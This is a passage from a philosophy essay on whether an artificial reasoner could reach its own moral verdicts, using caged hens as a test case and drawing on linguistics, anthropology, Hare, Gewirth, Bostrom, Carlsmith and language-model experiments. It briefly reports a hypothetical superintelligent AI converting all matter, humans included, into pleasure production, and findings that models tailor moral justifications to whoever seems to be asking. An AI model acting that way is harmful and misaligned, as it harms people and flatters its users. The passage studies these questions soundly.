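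They rely on a test devised by the philosopher Paul Grice. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" usually suggests that some are left, but she can take that back by adding "I don't mean that I left any", because listeners only infer the leftover cookies from the conversation. Someone who calls Tom a bachelor cannot add "I don't mean that he is unmarried", because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

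Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, applied the test to twelve thick terms. In a typical example, a speaker called Amy rude but denied saying anything negative about her. The 779 English speakers rated from 1 to 9 whether the speaker was contradicting herself. Denying something the words only suggested scored about 3, while denying part of a word's meaning, such as calling something a couch but denying that it was furniture, averaged 7.3. The thick terms scored much closer to the
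second group, at 6.6 when they described behaviour and 6.7 when they described character.

Of the twelve terms, "cruel" had the highest score. Calling Amy's behaviour cruel while denying that this was negative scored 8.05, almost the same as calling something a couch while denying that it is furniture (8.07). "Honest" had the lowest score, at 5.12. In general, the evaluation was harder to cancel for negative terms than for positive ones.

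So most English speakers would think a reasoner was contradicting itself if it called cages cruel but said it had nothing against them. They might well conclude that it had not understood the word. This gives premise 3 some support, but the shared meaning only connects "cruel" with "bad" and leaves open which acts are cruel. The Pupil could learn that connection perfectly from human texts and still have to find out whether caging hens is cruel.

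The test cannot show exactly how the evaluation is attached to the word. Willemsen and Reuter point out that speakers who use a thick term may presuppose the evaluation even if it is not part of the term's literal meaning, and that a presupposition can be just as hard to cancel. The results also do not show whether description and evaluation can be separated. Social norms may also have raised the scores for negative words. An insult can damage someone's reputation, so people may refuse to let a speaker take it back, whatever the word literally means.

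Later work disagrees about the difference between positive and negative terms. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, attribute it to our expectations, which a good act can either exceed or merely meet. A cashier who hands over the correct change is honest, but few customers would mean much praise by saying so. There is no comparable everyday level of cruelty that merely meets expectations. But *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), which combined the cancelling test with other measures in English, Dutch and Italian, found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms. It did find that thick terms behave differently from descriptive words that are equally pleasant or unpleasant. The evidence for a special link between thick terms and evaluation therefore looks stronger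 than the evidence for a contrast between "cruel" and "honest".

### Words for good in every language

The people in these experiments mostly answered in English, and English may be a poor guide to what humans in general can think. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have spent decades looking for meanings that every language can express and that nobody can define in simpler terms. They call these semantic primes and currently list 65, written in capitals to distinguish them from ordinary English words. The list includes GOOD, BAD, WANT, DO, NOT and BECAUSE, but it has no primes for "right", "wrong" or "ought".

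To find the equivalent of a prime in another language, researchers look for a word or fixed phrase that works in simple sentences such as "something bad happened to me" or "this person did something good". In Yankunytjatjara, a language of central Australia that Goddard has studied, the equivalents of GOOD and BAD are *palya* and *kura*.

Wierzbicka argues that "right" and "wrong" are much more local concepts than "good" and "bad". English speakers use the same two words to judge conduct and to say whether an answer is correct, a habit she traces to the religious and intellectual history of the English-speaking world. Speakers of many other languages judge conduct with their words for good and bad.

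If this is correct, thick concepts might be built from GOOD or BAD and other primes. For example, a simplified definition of "cruel" might be that someone did something very bad to someone else, knew that the other would feel something very bad because of it, and did not feel anything bad because of this. Many philosophers doubt that any such definition could capture a thick concept.

Other linguists have questioned the method, and their most important objection concerns words with several meanings. The Yankunytjatjara verb *kulini* covers both hearing and thinking, which might suggest that its speakers have one concept where English speakers have two. Goddard replies that the verb has two separate meanings, one for each prime. He may be right, and he supports this with grammatical evidence from the sentences in which each meaning occurs. But a researcher who can always divide a word's meaning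 until one part matches the prime will find an equivalent in any language. If *palya* also covered things that English speakers would call healthy or finished, a researcher could divide its meaning in the same way.

Researchers have closely studied the full list in only a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The list has also changed a great deal since 1972, when Wierzbicka proposed 14 primes that did not include GOOD or BAD.

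Even so, it is hard to name a language in which people cannot call things good or bad, and the evidence that humans share these two thin concepts is better than the evidence for any other pair. This is a problem for the Deriver, whose only evaluative concept is "ought". A language without a word for "ought" may still let its speakers express the concept. But "it is bad to keep hens like this" would not adequately translate the Deriver's verdict, because something can be bad and still be the best thing anyone can do. The speakers would need a longer phrase, perhaps "people can do something else, and it would be better". A Deriver with the concepts "good" and "bad" might be intelligible to more of humanity.

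Universal words for good and bad do not imply universal opinions about what is good, as Hare's cannibals illustrate.

### Loyalty and property in 60 societies

Anthropologists have studied whether human societies also agree about what is good. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematical study of how agents with partly conflicting interests act, to predict seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere would consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

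They tested this on a large archive of reports by anthropologists who had lived in the societies they described. From a sample of 60 societies, chosen to represent the major regions of the world, they extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics. Coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They made 962 such observations, and in 961 the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

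Coders found approval of respect for property in 90% of the societies, of helping family in 78% and of bravery in 53%, but of fair division in only 15%. Many of the missing cases probably reflect gaps in the archive, since societies with more paragraphs also showed more of the seven values. The coders also defined fairness narrowly, as dividing something that people might otherwise have fought over, and did not count general praise for sharing.

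The figure of 961 out of 962 is less decisive than it looks. The coding rules counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. More fundamentally, every paragraph already depended on an anthropologist's interpretation. An anthropologist has to decide which of a society's words mean "good" or "duty", and one way is to see whether people apply them to loyal sons and brave warriors. If Davidson was right, some of the agreement comes from the translation. But some of it must be a discovery, because an anthropologist who had worked out a people's word for "good" from other cases could still have found that they despised bravery.

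Three of the published comments on the study question whether the seven behaviours amount to morality. Paul Bloom notes that people also make moral judgments about sex, the treatment of the dead and punching a stranger in the face. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that some moral rules, such as the ban on selling kidneys, work against mutual benefit. David Wong points to conflicts between values. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness rather than their fathers. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the seven values, though they had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group first.

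A reasoner could learn everything that the 60 societies have in common and be no closer to a verdict on keeping hens in cages. None of the seven values concerns animals, except that respect for property applies to hens that somebody owns. In reply to Bloom, Curry and colleagues say that harm is not a basic moral category in their theory, and that whether people condemn it depends on its relation to cooperation. Farmers do not cooperate with hens as they do with neighbours.

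### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to analyze the remaining 196 societies in the archive, because reading thousands of paragraphs by hand is slow. For each of the seven values, they made one list of words for observing it and another for violating it, and the program counted how often those words appeared. They began with their own suggestions and those of five colleagues, then used a database of related words to find more. They had to remove some irrelevant results, such as synonyms for male genitalia that the database offered for "member".

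Most of the seven values again appeared in most of the 256 societies, and in every region. The counts matched the earlier hand-coding well enough for the researchers to treat the method as valid. They also showed small differences between regions and between ways of making a living, such as farming or herding.

The larger sample of 256 societies adds breadth but little independence, because it includes the original 60, the reports come from the same archive, and Curry helped design both studies. Counting words is also a cruder test of approval than reading paragraphs, since a passage explaining that nobody in a village admires courage still contains the word "courage". And the program counted English words chosen by the anthropologists or their translators, so it could not detect whether the people they described had a concept of "right" or only one of "good".

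### One species

Neighbouring societies borrow from each other and share ancestors, so a hundred of them may amount to only a few separate observations. Curry and colleagues took care to address this problem, which statisticians call non-independence. Choosing societies from distant regions reduces it but cannot remove it, because all of the societies are human.

Wierzbicka and Goddard's list of semantic primes, which they believe have words in every human language, includes HEAR and BODY as well as GOOD and BAD. Even if they are right, a reasoner without ears need not have the concept of hearing, which humans share because they all have ears. NOT and IF are different, because Davidson argued that an interpreter must find basic logic in any speaker whose preferences make sense. Finding GOOD in every human language doesn't show whether humans share the concept because of what they are like,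 as with hearing, or whether any such speaker must have it, as Davidson argued for basic logic.

Game theory might explain how agents without human biology could come to share some of our moral concepts. Genes explain why people favour their relatives, but any agents whose interests partly overlap can gain by coordinating, returning favours and splitting what they would otherwise fight over. A population of artificial reasoners that had never read a human text could therefore come to reward reciprocity and punish cheating. If they also used a word to commend those who returned favours, an interpreter would have good reason to try translating it as "good".

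Their agreement with humans would then be causally independent, since neither copied the other, but it would still be weak evidence that returning favours is good. Both populations would have come to approve of reciprocity because it is advantageous, whether or not it is good. They would be like the jurors in separate rooms who all became lenient because of the same sunny weather.

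## Deriving specific moral judgments from general concepts

The Deriver offers a way out of the dilemma only if it can reach a verdict on the cages from plain facts about hens and the concept "ought". Some philosophers doubt that anyone could get from plain facts to a concept such as "cruel" without already sharing the outlook of the people who use it. Others have tried to derive moral conclusions from "ought", or from the bare idea of acting for a purpose, and their attempts show where further moral assumptions tend to enter.

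### Cruel acts with nothing else in common

Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ in whether they are cruel unless they also differ in some other way, such as how much they hurt or why someone did them. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell pointed out that cruel acts might still share no feature that a person could pick out without using the concept of cruelty. Each act might be cruel because of plain facts about it, but those facts might have nothing in common from one act to the next. Someone could then read a very long list of cruel acts, described in plain terms, and have no idea how to continue it. Philosophers call this lack of a common feature shapelessness.

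Margaret Little illustrates the idea with examples that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but causing pain with a spinal tap isn't. Simon Kirchin adds that further details can keep reversing the verdict. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share after all.

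Bernard Williams used a similar idea to argue that nobody can split a thick concept into a plain description and a thin evaluation. If "cruel" just meant "has certain plain features, and is bad because of them", an anthropologist who shared none of a community's values could learn to spot those features and predict what the community would call cruel next, which Williams thought implausible.

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, shows that the argument rules out less than many philosophers have thought. She compares three analyses of "tactful":

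1. An act is tactful if it has a specific plain property T and is good because it has T. Anything with T is good.
2. An act is tactful if it has T and is good because it has T, but whether T makes an act good depends on the context, in a way that no finite set of principles could capture.
3. An act is tactful if it is good because of some plain features of a general kind, such as features to do with showing concern for other people's feelings. The meaning of the word leaves open which features those are.

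Williams's argument works only against the first analysis, under which the anthropologist only needs to look for T. Under the other two, the anthropologist would have to judge what is good, or at least would find it very hard to manage without doing so.

The Deriver needs the third analysis. Suppose that a cruel act is, roughly, one that people ought not to do because of the suffering it causes and the agent's attitude to that suffering. The Deriver already knows which acts cause suffering and what the agents were thinking. It could use "ought" to judge which of those acts people should not do for that reason, and so arrive at "cruel" without copying anyone's use of the word. Unlike Williams's anthropologist, who fails because he makes no evaluations, the Deriver can make some.

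McDowell's own point is a greater threat because, as Roberts explains, it covers thin concepts as well as thick ones. If the acts that people ought to do have nothing in common that anyone could state in plain terms, no principle of the form "people ought to do whatever has feature F" is both true and complete. The Deriver could not find such a principle to apply to hens. It would have to judge each case separately, and it is unclear what it would base those judgments on.

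Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature and notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen also separates two easily confused claims. The first is that someone can understand the word "cruel" without knowing which plain features cruel acts share. This is plausible, since people who understand the word can be wrong about which acts are cruel. The second is that there are no such features to discover, even by moral inquiry. Only the second claim would stop the Deriver from finding a principle.

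Väyrynen also argues that many words with no evaluative meaning are just as hard to explain in other terms. For example, it is hard to say what all painful things share without using the concept of pain. Some biological concepts for the structures of organisms may also have no equivalent in other terms, because a structure can keep its role in development even when the underlying genes change. If so, the difficulty of describing cruelty in other words gives no particular reason to think that only people with the right values can detect it.

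### Learning a word from a finite number of examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). In their opening example, we learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that it saved a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that it led to many more deaths, and judge it wrong again. Each new piece of descriptive information changes our moral judgment.

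Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's two main arguments. People learn a word such as "cruel" from a finite number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. The three philosophers think the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern, perhaps a very complicated one, which the learner has picked up. The pattern need not be a simple feature. If some games have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, then all games share the more complex feature of having F1 or F2 or F3.

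Their other argument is that words apply to things because of how those things are. This is why we ask defenders of abortion to explain why they oppose infanticide. If there were no factual pattern to cruel acts, it would be incredible that people apply the word "cruel" so consistently.

Tsu offers several replies to the first argument. If the pattern is very complicated, we need an explanation of how people with limited minds learn it, and hardly anyone has tried to state the pattern for "game". Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn what is typical of a category rather than what all its members share, since they identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. Competence might also consist of rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. McDowell explains competence by the way of life that speakers share. A Chinese observer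 may see filial piety in an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why anyone calls them pious.

Tsu counters the second argument by pointing out that people consistently call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although the two minerals differ in structure and chemical composition.

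These replies show that people can use a word like "cruel" competently without having found one feature common to every case. They do less to rule out a machine learning our use of the word, because typical cases and rules with exceptions are also patterns, though looser ones, and a machine could learn those too.

But reproducing our use of "cruel" is different from judging which acts are cruel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans are wrong about 50 acts out of 1,000. A machine that has learned human usage perfectly will be wrong about the same 50. Like the Pupil's copied verdict on the cages, its verdict adds nothing for someone who already knows what humans think about the act. If nobody has considered the act yet, the machine can predict what people would think, but its prediction is no better evidence of whether the act is cruel than their opinion would be.

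So if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right about learning, the Pupil's task is possible, but if Williams is right, an outsider cannot do it. Neither conclusion settles whether the Deriver can judge the acts for itself. The argument that words apply because of how things are is more relevant, because it also covers "ought". If it is sound, something about the cages makes it true or false that people ought not to use them, and the Deriver can look for it among the plain facts, all of which it has.

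### Hare's derivation

R. M. Hare thought that "ought" had enough structure to support a complete moral theory. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a creditor, B, who could imprison his debtor, A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare had no logical objection to B simply deciding to do it. But if B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he accepts a principle that applies to all debtors. B himself owes money to C, so he must also accept that C ought to imprison him, and he is unlikely to accept that.

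Hare developed this into an argument for preference utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagines a driver who wants to move someone else's bicycle so that she can park her car. Being unable to park would greatly inconvenience her, while the cyclist only mildly dislikes having his bicycle moved. Hare gives no figures, so suppose the driver's preference for moving the bicycle has strength 4 and the cyclist's preference against it has strength 3. *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz, 2009) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

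1. If the driver judges that she ought to move the bicycle, she prescribes moving it.
2. Moral judgments are universal, so she also prescribes moving it in every situation with the same general features. One of these is an imaginary situation in which she is the cyclist, with his body, character and desires.
3. She knows that in his position she would want people to leave the bicycle alone, with strength 3.
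4. Anyone who fully knows what they would want in an imaginary situation must now want the same thing for that situation, just as strongly. So she now has a preference of strength 3 against moving the bicycle in the imaginary situation.
5. She needs one prescription for both situations, and her stronger preference wins by 4 to 3. She ought to move the bicycle.
6. With more people, the same reasoning leads to whatever best satisfies all their preferences together.

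The first two lines are claims about what "ought" means, and many philosophers would accept something like them. The third assumes that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared on one scale. Rabinowicz calls this assumption highly contentious, while Hare largely took it for granted.

Substantive moral content seems to enter at line 4. Hare thought the line was true by definition, because he held that the word "I" is partly prescriptive. On his view, to think of someone in an imaginary situation as me is already to care about what he wants. Rabinowicz doubts this. If I were sadistic, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this does not make me want my sadistic self to succeed. The principle may need an exception for corrupt preferences, but then the Deriver would have to know which preferences are corrupt, and it could not work that out from the concept of "ought" alone.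 Without an exception, a torturer's enjoyment counts in the same way as his victim's pain, a moral claim that many people reject.

Line 5 has a different problem, which G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed. When the driver weighs two desires of her own about one situation, they conflict because she cannot satisfy both. But here her preferences concern different situations. Moving the bicycle satisfies her preference about the actual situation and doesn't frustrate her preference about the imaginary one, which will never happen.

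Hare's remedy was to extend each preference to the other situation and see which prevails. This works for two people, but Rabinowicz uses an example with three to show that it fails in general. A lecturer wants to cycle to work, with strength 4. Two students are waiting for him and want him to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. Utilitarianism implies that he should drive, because the students' preferences add up to 5. But if he extends his own preference to the situation in which he is the first student, it outweighs that student's preference by 4 to 3. In the situation in which he is the second student, it outweighs that student's by 4 to 2. The students' preferences are never added together, so he cycles.

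Persson suggests that the lecturer should pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, so he should drive. This gives the utilitarian answer, but the lecturer does know who he is, and rationality normally requires people to use what they know. Telling him to ignore it looks like requiring him to be impartial, which reintroduces moral content. Hare did not adopt Persson's suggestion. Rabinowicz finds Hare's own alternative unsatisfactory, and now also doubts a repair that he and Bertil Strömberg proposed in 1996.

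Another objection is that people with strong ideals can escape the argument. Hare accepted in 1963 that a "fanatic" could do so. A creditor, for example, might be so convinced that debtors deserve harsh treatment that he would willingly go to prison himself if he were in debt. Hare later answered that ideals are just universal preferences, and count only according to how many people hold them and how strongly. On this view, an animal-rights campaigner's conviction that cages are wrong is weighed against other people's preference for cheap eggs. The campaigner would probably reply that she was making a claim about what is right, not adding a preference to the total.

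If the derivation worked, it would give the Deriver a method for judging the cages. Hare allowed people to imagine being something other than a human, even a stove or a tree, though he thought imagining those was pointless because they would have nothing to care about. Hens do have preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shed of 10,000 caged hens supplies 15,000 people, each of whom wants cheaper eggs with strength 1. If each hen's aversion to her cage has strength 2, the total is 15,000 − 20,000 = −5,000, and people ought not to use the cages. If it has strength 1, the total is 15,000 − 10,000 = 5,000, and they may. The verdict depends on how strong a hen's preference is compared with a shopper's, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

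Many philosophers doubted that prescribing universally could by itself commit anyone to such a distinctive theory. Hare himself accepted that anyone can avoid the conclusion by refusing to make moral judgments at all. Refusing would not help the Deriver, which has been asked to make a moral judgment. Even a successful derivation would not answer Eklund's question of why anyone should prefer our moral concepts to slightly different ones.

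### Gewirth's argument and the computer

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth started from even less than Hare. In *Reason and Morality* he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradicting themselves, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, summarise the main steps:

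1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Any reasoner that acts for a purpose could make this argument about itself, so András Kornai has proposed its conclusion as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence. A machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

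Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tested whether the conclusion of Gewirth's argument follows from its premises. They translated the argument into the formal language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, using a logic designed for reasoning about obligations. They were demonstrating a method and took no position on whether Gewirth was right. The program could verify the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop, but they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated to make the proof work.

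The table gives the premises that the formal proof uses at each stage, in plain words.

| Stage of the argument | Premises in the formal version | Moral content |
|---|---|---|
| From acting to valuing | If an agent acts on a purpose, it is good for that agent | None, if "good" means only that the agent values it |
| From valuing to needing | Whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good for that agent. Agents need freedom and well-being for every purpose | None, though the claim about every purpose is open to doubt |
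| From "good for me" to "ought" | If something is possible and necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be the case | Most of it |
| From "ought" to non-interference | What ought to be the case ought to be possible. Something is impossible if and only if someone interferes with it | Some |
| From one agent to all | What holds for an arbitrary agent holds for every agent | None |

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply the premise in the third row and both premises in the fourth. The first premise in the fourth row replaces Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", which was too weak for the proof. The replacement is close to Gewirth's own statement that if I ought to do something, I ought to be free to do it.

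The premise about interference is that something is impossible if and only if someone interferes with it. This oddly implies that if an illness makes well-being impossible for a patient, someone must be interfering with the patient's well-being. A more careful definition might avoid this.

The third row is much more important. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe its premise as an intuitive idea about "seeking the good", namely that an agent has an instrumental obligation to pursue what it necessarily values. An instrumental obligation is usually an obligation for that agent. If I need to be free, then I ought to protect my freedom. But the "ought" in the formal premise isn't assigned to any agent. The premise is only that my freedom ought to be the case, and a few lines later they derive that everyone else ought not to interfere with it.

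Critics had long suspected a gap at this point. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is quite different from having a right to it. Others have pointed out that the agent makes the claim on prudential grounds. A burglar needs his freedom and wants householders not to interfere with it. By the same reasoning, he must admit that a householder needs her freedom and wants him not to interfere with it, but he may still see no reason to help her get what she wants.

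Gewirth replied that the burglar cannot treat his own case as special. If he claims a right to freedom simply because he is an agent, consistency requires him to grant the same right to every agent. This is a good reply if the burglar has claimed a right. But he may have claimed only that he wants to be left alone, and when his case is generalized, it follows only that every agent wants to be left alone. In the formal version, he can avoid the conclusion without contradicting himself by rejecting the premise in the third row.

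This undermines the main attraction of the argument. Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's best-known defender, presents the conclusion as having the same status for an agent as the law of non-contradiction. The computer proved only that the conclusion follows from the premises. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which also describes the project, says the software helped to find and fix minor issues. They may be minor as repairs to a proof, but the step from "good for me" to "ought" is the one that matters for the Deriver, and the proof assumes it. The software also confirmed that the premises are consistent by finding a model in which they are all true, but that model contains only one individual, so there is nobody else whose rights that individual must respect.

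Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of the three added premises, regards them as independent and accepts everything else. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The proof alone can't give the conclusion more support than that, even if many computers check it.

The argument also does little to settle how hens should be treated. It gives rights to any individual that acts voluntarily on purposes it has chosen. A hen looks for somewhere to lay and scratches for food, but it is unclear whether she chooses these purposes in Gewirth's sense. The formal version does not resolve this, because it leaves "acts on a purpose" undefined. If hens do qualify, keeping them in small cages almost certainly violates their right to freedom, but if they do not, the argument implies nothing about their treatment.

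Hare's and Gewirth's conclusions are also hard to combine. If enough people strongly want to lock up one innocent person, preference utilitarianism may require it, while Gewirth's principle gives that person a right not to be locked up. Each philosopher thought that reflecting on very general concepts led to his conclusion, and they cannot both be right. A Deriver that announced either conclusion should explain to its listeners where the premises of the two arguments differ.

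### An AI told to do what is right

A machine might succeed where Hare and Gewirth failed. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a proposal in which designers tell a superintelligent AI to do what is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to find out what that is, instead of giving it a list of moral rules. The designers would only need to make sure that the AI understood the question, perhaps by giving it the ability to understand what people mean by "morally right".

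Bostrom compares this with another proposal, that the AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. That proposal requires designers to choose whose wishes count and how to resolve conflicts between them. An AI that aimed at moral rightness would not depend on those choices.

The risks Bostrom describes correspond to problems already raised for the Deriver. Philosophers disagree about what "morally right" means, and an AI with a subtly wrong definition could do terrible things. There may be no moral truths, so Bostrom suggests giving the AI a fallback, such as shutting itself down. Or the AI may find the truth and act on it in ways humans would hate. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, for instance, the AI might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom therefore discusses a weaker version,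 in which the AI would choose among morally permissible actions according to what humanity would want.

The weaker version still relies on the AI to work out what is permissible. Both versions assume that once an AI has our concept of rightness, the concept and the facts together determine which actions are right, even in circumstances no human has imagined.

### Extending a concept without making a mistake

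In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, doubts that this assumption is safe. He describes much of philosophy as deciding how to apply concepts to unfamiliar cases. People start with judgments about familiar cases, propose a principle that would explain them, and test it on new ones. When the principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until their principles and judgments fit together as well as possible, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

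Two reasoners could start with the same judgments and reach different conclusions because they revised different things. Carlsmith's example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this question. People might still care a great deal about extending it in their own way, even if they cannot say what that way is and it depends on accidents of human psychology.

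Carlsmith presents this contingency as plausible rather than established, and leaves open that some way of doing moral philosophy is objectively correct. If he is right, teaching an AI to do ethics would be less like teaching it mathematics and more like bringing it up in a particular culture. He thinks different alien species might converge on similar ways of predicting whether a new technology is safe, because they could eventually check their predictions against events, but ethics has no such test.

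Imagine two reasoners that share our concept of cruelty and agree with us about beaten dogs, starved prisoners and spinal taps, but disagree about keeping hens in cages. One extends the concept by asking how much the victim suffers, and it calls the cages cruel. The other gives more weight to whether the victim has lost something it once had, and it doesn't call the cages cruel, because most caged hens have never lived outside one. They disagree even though neither has misunderstood the word, overlooked a fact or reasoned badly.

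This differs from the case of conflicting alternatives, where two communities have different concepts from the start. But as Carlsmith notes, the line between a starting concept and a method of extending it is not always clear. He imagines an AI that starts with "schmonesty", a concept that overlaps heavily with honesty, and extends it by "schmilosophy" rather than philosophy. When such an AI reaches a surprising conclusion about lying, observers may be unable to tell whether the concept or the method led to it.

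If nothing settles which extension of the concept is correct, there would be no fact about whether the cages are cruel until someone chose one, so it is unclear what an independent verdict would be evidence for. As on Jackson's theory, people could still learn from a machine what they would conclude after much longer and better reflection. But such a verdict would depend on human ways of thinking, so it could not reveal whether those ways of thinking were at fault.

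Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be able to reason in this human way, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to. For many purposes the match need not be perfect, since an AI guided by schmonesty might be honest enough in every case that matters. He also observes that when it is unclear how a concept applies to an unusual case, the answer often matters less. For example, it may not matter much whether a self-replicating computer pattern counts as alive. This observation helps little with hens, because farmers keep billions of them and people's uncertainty about whether the cages are cruel does not make the hens suffer any less.

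Carlsmith's argument may overstate how free reasoners are to differ. We would expect humans to disagree about pigs if there were no right answer, but also if there were one that was hard to find. Some of the standards philosophers use also apply to non-human reasoners. Any careful reasoner has to avoid contradictions and has some reason to prefer simple principles to complicated ones. Nobody has shown whether these standards eliminate most of the possible extensions or hardly any.

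Carlsmith suggests letting AI systems reflect on their own ethical views in a safely contained setting and studying what they conclude. If systems with the same starting judgments kept reaching different conclusions, and nobody could find a mistake in any of them, the case for contingency would be stronger. Agreement would be harder to interpret if the systems had all learned to reason from human writing.

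## Experiments on what language models absorb along with moral words

The Pupil learned the word "cruel" by reading human text, as language models do. Even if the concept does not require human opinions about which acts are cruel, a real model might absorb those opinions along with the word.

In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues studied how a model that nobody had trained to make moral judgments represented short questions about whether to do something, such as kill people or kill time. A model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. One direction in that space ran roughly from things people think they should do to things they think they should not. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as evidence that models arrange moral judgments much as humans do. But it also mentions findings that models may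 affirm an abstract principle and then judge a concrete case differently, and that they adapt their moral justifications to whoever seems to be asking.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues took a more direct approach by training a model, Delphi, on 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations. They released it in 2021 and described it in a journal article in 2025. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong but killing a bear to save your child as fine. It is weak evidence about whether a model absorbs moral opinions by learning moral words, because its designers supplied the opinions deliberately. To test that, experimenters need to keep the moral words in the training text and change the opinions.

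### Models that have read nothing recent

Old books come close to meeting that requirement. English speakers in 1910 used "wrong" and "cruel" much as people do now, but many held different views about spanking children or hiring married women. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists several groups' models trained only on text from before a cut-off date, including Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from digitised books. The largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

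In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie's moral views with those of GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model. They turned opinion poll questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can already support the household. The sentences contained no explicitly moral words, so any verdict had to come from the model. The researchers sampled each model 25 times per sentence, asking first for a one-word judgment and then for a reason.

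The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve topics. In Talkie's answers, spanking a misbehaving child was "justifiable" because it stops him from doing worse, and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful" because racial differences were hostile to harmony.

The models differ less about morality in general than ten out of twelve suggests, because Yakura and colleagues wanted contested topics and drew four of the twelve from a list of survey questions on which public opinion had moved especially far. Talkie and GPT-5.5 might agree completely on whether it is wrong to humiliate people for fun. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a position in 94 of 300 initial samples, so the researchers made it choose a side. Because GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in much more than its training data, a better comparison would use the modern twin that talkie-lm has released, which has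 the same design as Talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation.

It is also unclear whose opinions Talkie absorbed. Eight of the topics came from old Gallup polls, and Talkie was on the same side as the earliest available result for five of them, where guessing would average four. The polls date from after Talkie's cut-off, some by decades, so they are an imperfect guide to opinion in 1930. Talkie's training texts are also a narrow sample. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* asked 70 instances of Talkie about themselves. They overwhelmingly described themselves as male, often said they lived in London, and gave professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test for historical models, warns that a model trained on old texts may not capture how their writers thought.

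Modern opinion can also leak in. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly identifies the American president in 1936. Training a model to hold a conversation is a particular risk, because developers usually rely on example answers or ratings from modern models. To reduce this risk, Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if its words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

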